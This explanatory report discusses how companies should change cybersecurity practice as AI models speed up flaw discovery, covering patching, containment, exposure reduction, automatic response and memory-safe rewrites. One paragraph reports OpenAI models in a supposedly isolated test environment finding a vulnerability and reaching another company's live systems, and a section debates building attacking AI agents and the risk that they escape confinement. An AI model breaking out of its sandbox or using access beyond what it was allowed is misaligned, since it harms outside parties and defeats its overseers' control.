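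Companies did much better with their own code, which they could patch without having to persuade outsiders to do the work. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that is generally available.

Anthropic has since offered more help, including $35 million in credits for groups that work with maintainers. Open Source For You reports that the credits will go first to a small number of larger pilot projects. Open-source projects have also been able to get free regular scans since October. But credits pay for model usage, and the maintainers said they lacked time. A model can save them some time by drafting patches, but they still have to decide whether to trust them.

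### Who misses out?

The wholesaler has almost no code of its own to scan, so it benefits only when its suppliers scan theirs. It will benefit least where a plugin has one part-time author.

Defenders of old systems gain even less from AI tools. A model can find a flaw in an unsupported version of PHP, but PHP's developers will not fix it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and old technology. These organisations face the same better-equipped attackers as everybody else but lack the staff to use AI defences. A better model would not help them much unless somebody also paid to replace their old systems.

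Whole countries can also lose access. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Project Glasswing expanded abroad, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and on 1 July Fable, the more widely used model, returned to other countries. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, no government had previously enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. A hospital abroad that had built its defences around one of these models would have lost it overnight, through no fault of its own or Anthropic's.

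Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of countries could build their own frontier model. They suggest negotiating guaranteed access, sharing resources within a region, and keeping open-weight models as a reserve. Those models are weaker than the ones they would replace. The open-weight Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice using any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models succeeded with an average of 20. For now, Woodward and Rogoyski consider the danger "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still depend on basic failings that any country can correct without a frontier model.

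Excluding a country's companies can also harm customers elsewhere. Tenda and TOTOLINK sell routers abroad, and criminals already build networks of infected routers and cameras for attacks. If these makers search their code with weaker tools, the flaws they miss will remain in their foreign customers' routers too. Some of the researchers who stopped examining Glasswing firms' code seem to have moved to Chinese products, which would help, but Mosk warns that this result depends on very few people.

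### Should defenders build AI that attacks?

Zhuo and colleagues think that sharing defensive tools is not enough and that defenders must also build AI agents that can attack. Attackers will have capable agents whatever AI companies do, because criminals can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Ordinary scanners list possible flaws but are poor at predicting which ones an attacker could use and in what order, whereas an agent can find this out by trying to break in.

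The AI Security Institute's trial gives some support to this last step, because the agents that attacked its platform produced clearer results than the model that read its code.

Zhuo and colleagues want tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained for the task rather than ones that follow a fixed procedure. They would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges and use what the agents learn to train separate agents that can only defend.

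Confinement may fail. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's poor isolation and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue". Their explanation is still a reason to worry about the proposal, because less experienced organisations would have to isolate agents built specifically to break into systems.

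Someone could also steal the agents. Zhuo and colleagues themselves argue that restricting access to AI models fails in the long run because models leak or somebody copies them. The same would apply to an agent that a government had trained to attack. It is also not obvious how to make an agent that can "only defend". Anthropic says the abilities that let a security team find and fix a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it.

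Another objection is that attacking agents mainly help with finding flaws, which already takes little effort. They would show maintainers which of the many reports they receive describe flaws an attacker could actually use, but somebody would still have to write and test each fix.

The question has also changed since Zhuo and colleagues published their paper in February 2026. As Mosk notes, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. Its hacking ability came with improvements in reasoning about code and working independently. If general models keep improving, they will be able to carry out attacks whether or not defenders build agents for that purpose, and the practical decision is who may use them with fewer safeguards. A vetted testing company can already apply to use Mythos 5.1 to attack a client's network. Such a test is worth paying for if the client has someone to fix what the testers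 find.

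## What would a change of doctrine consist of?

The wholesaler's forgotten storage device may never get another patch, so a rule that starts with patching cannot protect it. Four design changes would make a company less dependent on patches: containing intruders, exposing fewer systems, letting software respond to an attack before a person does, and using programs in which whole classes of flaw cannot occur.

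### Containment before patching

Most companies trust a server until somebody finds signs of a break-in. In a containment-first programme, defenders assume that an attacker can take over any system within reach, and they plan for what the attacker will do next.

Suppose an intruder controls the wholesaler's web shop. The server may connect only to the payment company and a few other approved addresses, so the intruder cannot use it to download more tools. The network is segmented, so the intruder cannot reach payroll from the shop. A stolen staff password is useless without the matching hardware key. If the intruder wrecks the shop, the company restores it from backup, which it has practised doing.

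Evron and colleagues claim in their April briefing that one of these measures, filtering outgoing traffic, stopped every public exploit for Log4j. In December 2021 the public learned that Log4j, a Java library that programs use to keep logs, treated certain expressions in logged text as instructions. An attacker could put such an expression in the address of a web page they requested, and the server would log it.

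*A Log4j Retrospective Part 2* (Gero, 2022) explains how the expression led to a takeover. It made the server contact the attacker's machine, which replied with the location of a program. The server then downloaded and ran the program. A filter that blocks connections to unknown machines stops this attack.

But attackers could also steal secrets without running a program. They made the server look up an internet name that contained one of its secrets, such as the key to the company's Amazon cloud account. The company's own name service (DNS) then passed the query, with the secret in it, to the attacker's name service. Gero reports that attackers did this. The security company Spyderbat warned that traffic filters might prevent takeovers but still let secrets out this way. The briefing's claim is therefore true of takeovers but too strong for Log4j attacks in general, unless a company also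 restricted which names its servers could look up.

The case still supports containment, because a company that already had the filter was protected against takeover before it had a patch to install. According to CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities* (2021), attacks began around 1 December, nine days before the flaw became public.

Filters like this take work to maintain. A rule that blocks everything not on a list also blocks whatever staff forgot to list. Isovalent (2021), which sells network software, warns that a company can cause its own outage this way. Every exception for a supplier opens a route that an intruder might use.

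Containment also would not protect the customers' orders on the shop's own server, and a company that patched slowly because it had containment would lose those orders more often. The company therefore needs to patch quickly too, but it can put containment in place before anyone knows of a flaw.

### Which controls go with fewer breaches?

Insurers and brokers know which customers reported an incident and which defences those customers said they had. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares these two sets of records for US claims in the year to November 2021. For each defence, the broker divided the incident rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it.

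| Control | Incident rate without it, divided by rate with it | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96 percent |
| Managed administrator rights on PCs | 2.92 | 35 percent |
| Advanced security software on PCs and servers | 2.23 | 82 percent |
| Monitoring team with alert thresholds | 2.19 | 88 percent |
| Seven-day target for high-severity patches | 2.19 | 24 percent |
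| Seven-day target for critical patches | 1.57 | 53 percent |

The 5.58 is weak evidence for the tools themselves. Only 4 percent of companies lacked them, and those companies probably lacked much else. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so it could not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of whatever else those companies lacked.

Some of the other results make little sense as cause and effect. A fast target for critical patches seems to help less than a fast target for less serious ones. Requiring a second login factor for administrators scored 0.85 on its own, which would mean it made incidents slightly more likely. Perhaps the companies that attackers target most are also the most likely to adopt it.

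*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies, including Marsh McLennan's. Reducing exposure consistently ranked first and fast patching second. Few of the studies were designed to test cause and effect, and most measured what researchers could see by scanning a company from outside. Segmentation, the central measure of a containment-first programme, is not among the controls the review ranks. There is therefore almost no statistical evidence for or against it, and the case for it still depends on attacks such as NotPetya.

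There is more evidence on strong authentication. In a Microsoft study that the review cites, a second login factor reduced the risk of an account takeover by 99 percent. Marsh McLennan found a much smaller effect, a ratio of 1.44, for companies that required a second factor for all remote logins, administrators and sensitive data. The gap may exist because attackers need only one login page that a company forgot to protect. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* describes forensic reports in which stolen credentials and missing second factors were the root cause of roughly 40 to 60 percent of incidents. Most of the rest involved flaws that attackers exploited within weeks of publication, and few involved zero-days.

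In February 2024, ransomware criminals got in through the remote-access portal of Change Healthcare, a US medical-billing processor that did not require its employees to log in with a second factor. Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* (2024) puts the cost to the parent company at $872 million or more, and also blames a poor backup strategy.

Having backups may not be enough. The review cites a study in which ransomware victims with backups were as likely to pay as those without. But 65 percent of victims who were able to recover paid, compared with 84 percent of those who were not. A company should therefore practise restoring its systems as well as checking that its backups exist.

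All these figures are a weak guide for small firms. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) estimates that only about 10 percent of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance.

### Exposing less

A change of doctrine would require companies to justify every service they expose to the internet. At present they tend to leave a service there as long as people use it and someone patches it. Companies would also retire systems that nobody can maintain and remove software that nobody needs, because even attackers with very good models cannot exploit a program that has been uninstalled.

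*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites the insurer Coalition's finding that customers using unsupported software were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. At-Bay, another insurer, had a claim rate of 0.19 percent for customers running Microsoft's Exchange mail software and 0.07 percent for those using Google's cloud email. Products that companies buy for protection also add exposure. According to Team Cymru, about half of the incidents in the forensic reports came through VPNs or firewalls.

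The evidence for exposure reduction is somewhat weaker than its first place in the review suggests. The review counts Marsh McLennan's figure of 5.58 as evidence for it, but the question behind that figure was about tools that enforce settings, and a company can have those tools without reducing its exposure. A company can also remove only so much without shrinking its business. In one study of web-hosting companies, size alone explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3 percent.

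The price is lost convenience, such as no longer opening the office file server from home, and sometimes expensive new equipment.

Moving email to a cloud provider is probably worthwhile for a firm without security staff, because the provider can fix a flaw for every customer overnight, but a bank with its own specialists has less to gain. A sceptic could also object that the move only shifts the exposure to the provider, where one flaw could affect every customer at once. In IBM's figures, also in the review, cloud migration is associated with costlier breaches.

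### Automatic response

A monitoring team usually investigates an alarm before anyone disconnects a machine. Under Schwartau's test, P > D + R, a system's protections must delay an intruder for longer than detection and response take combined. If intruders need only 20 minutes, investigating first is too slow. A company can instead decide in advance which actions software may take without human approval, such as disconnecting a laptop or locking an account.

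Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives some indirect evidence. Each additional 25 percent of PCs running software that detects and responds to attacks was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious incident. Both results may partly reflect better management in general. In the attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, an automatic block could have followed the alarm within seconds instead of 19 hours, if the alarm had identified the right machine.

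False alarms can do a lot of damage. On 21 April 2010 a faulty update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake an essential part of Windows XP for a virus and remove it. Computers around the world crashed or kept restarting, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations.

A company can estimate which actions are worth automating. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that immediate action prevents and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Automatic action pays if

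q × L > (1 − q) × F

If 99 out of 100 alarms are false, L has to be more than 99 times F. Cutting off a laptop for an hour might cost $50, so doing it automatically pays if it prevents a loss of more than $4,950. Taking the wholesaler's shop offline might cost $5,000 in sales, so the loss prevented would have to exceed $495,000. With a better alarm that is right one time in five, the threshold for the shop falls to $20,000. Most companies could therefore start by automating laptop cut-offs and wait to automate shop shutdowns until they have measured how often their alarms are wrong.

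Attackers can also abuse automatic response by setting off alarms on purpose, so that the company disconnects its own machines. Limiting how many machines the software may disconnect without a person's approval reduces this risk and also helps with ordinary mistakes. A quick way to reconnect machines reduces the risk too. Chismon's doubts about AI agents that defend live systems apply much less to a fixed rule that can only disconnect a laptop.

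### Removing whole classes of flaw

Software makers have mostly found and fixed flaws one at a time. Some design choices can rule out a whole class of them.

The best-known class is memory flaws. In languages such as C, the programmer must track which parts of memory the program may use and when it has finished with them. A mistake can let an attacker overwrite something important. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these mistakes, largely because its compiler rejects code that contains them.

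Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws made up 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76 percent in 2019, after it began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. The number of memory flaws fell too, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

Old code was harder to deal with because rewriting it took too much work. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year to translate it into Rust. Sumner did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

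Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude translated the other files in parallel. Two more copies reviewed each change, told to look only for faults. None of the code worked at first, but Bun already had a test suite with a million language-independent checks, so Claude could keep correcting the code until it passed. By July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version in Claude Code, running on what he believed were millions of devices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, but anyone can examine the code.

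The new version is still less safe than "written in Rust" suggests. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", and the compiler does not check every use of memory inside them. Sumner kept close to the structure of the old code and left reducing the unsafe blocks for later. In May, a commenter quoted in *AI and Rust triggers*, a FreeBSD forum thread, counted 10,428 unsafe blocks. The compiler also accepted code that released a piece of memory while another library was still using it, a mistake that a reviewing copy caught. Bun still includes a lot of C and C++ as well.

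The flaw that Mythos Preview found in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor had a similar cause. Carlini and colleagues explain that such a program has to work directly with the hardware's memory, so it cannot avoid unsafe operations, and the flaw was in one of them. A customer renting a virtual machine could have used it to write into the host's memory and crash the host. Memory-safe languages reduce the amount of code where these flaws can occur, so reviewers can concentrate on the unsafe parts. This helps less when a program has ten thousand unsafe blocks than when it has a few dozen.

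CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects existing C programs without a full rewrite. Each pointer, the value a program uses to locate something in memory, also carries limits on what it may reach, and the processor enforces them. An attacker may still crash the program. Software makers have to recompile their programs and make some changes, and ordinary PCs and servers do not have such processors. The UK's NCSC recommends CHERI to vendors (Paganini, 2026, *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*), but a wholesaler cannot buy it for its shop this year.

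Formal proof goes further than fuzzing because it can cover every possible input up to a given size. It used to take specialists years. Verifying the small operating-system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that others had missed for years. The seL4 proof, however, covered much more about what the program does.

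AI suits this work because a small, trusted program checks each proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

But the checker cannot establish whether people have proved the right property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that the test programs finish without a crash or memory error, but not that the libraries give correct answers.

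None of these methods, as used so far, would have caught the WordPress flaw of July 2026. WordPress's programmers already work in PHP, a memory-safe language, and the attack did not depend on crashing the program. A proof could have excluded the flaw only if somebody had first specified that each request must run under its own permission check.

In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, which sells formal methods, hopes that security will no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* more cautiously suggests verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk start, alongside other measures that work sooner and on larger programs. That approach seems right for the next few years. Most companies can contribute only by preferring suppliers that formally verify their software.

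### Is any of this new?

Hardly any of this doctrine is new. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to give every program the fewest privileges it needs and to keep protection mechanisms small. Zero trust and BeyondCorp are also years older than Mythos Preview. During the Log4j emergency, CISA and seven partner agencies told organisations to treat vulnerable systems as compromised and isolate them until they were fixed and checked. CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02* suggested a separate network for such systems and called a web firewall "an important, but incomplete, solution".

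The assumption now covers more systems. In 2021 the agencies applied it to machines with a known or suspected flaw, while advice such as NCSC New Zealand's now applies it to whole organisations before anyone has found a flaw. Translating half a million lines of code or proving a library free of crashes also no longer takes years. A company that never followed the old advice would still be changing its doctrine by adopting it now.

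### A small firm and a hospital

Attackers can now use the same AI tools against a twelve-person design studio and a hospital. The studio keeps its email, files and accounts in cloud services, and the only IT equipment it owns is laptops. The hospital has thousands of PCs, plus scanners and patient monitors that run unsupported versions of Windows.

| | Design studio | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Passkeys on every account, fewer permissions, a separate tested copy of all files | List of old devices, no internet access for them, second factor on all remote logins, rehearsal without computers |
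| Wait for evidence | A paid monitoring service, AI agents for defence | Automatic disconnection of clinical devices, early replacement of well-isolated ones |
| Hard to reverse | A new cloud provider, deletion of old client files | A rebuilt network, new scanners |

The studio has no internal network to segment. It can limit the damage from a break-in by restricting permissions instead, because a thief who takes over an employee's account can delete whatever that employee can delete. The studio can remove unneeded permissions in an afternoon and restore them the next day if somebody complains. Its separate copy of the files should be with a different company, under a different login. Its laptops can update themselves, and its providers patch everything else.

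A monitoring service is less urgent, and the studio should first ask for evidence that the service can detect a stolen cloud login. Changing providers would take months, and little public evidence yet shows which providers cope best with AI-assisted attacks. Deleting old client files leaves less to steal, but deletion is permanent, so the studio should first check how long the law requires it to keep them.

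The hospital can isolate its old devices without waiting for better tests of the latest models, because the devices will never be safe to expose, whether those models are twice as good at attacking or a hundred times as good. Engineers should first record which connections each device uses, because a scanner that cannot send its images to the doctors also endangers patients. They can then block most internet access within days and tighten the internal network rules ward by ward, so that a mistake affects only one ward.

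Automatic disconnection is reasonable for the hospital's office PCs, but not yet for a patient monitor that a nurse is watching from another room. Even the NCSC's update-by-default policy makes exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Paganini. The hospital could run the software for some months in a mode that only records what it would have disconnected, and count the mistakes.

A full network rebuild is hard to reverse, but WannaCry and NotPetya had already given hospitals good reasons to start one in 2017. By contrast, a well-isolated scanner may be able to stay in use until its planned retirement, and a replacement bought in a hurry could tie the hospital to its maker for ten years or more. Before signing a contract, the hospital should get the maker to commit to security patches for as long as the hospital expects to use the machine.
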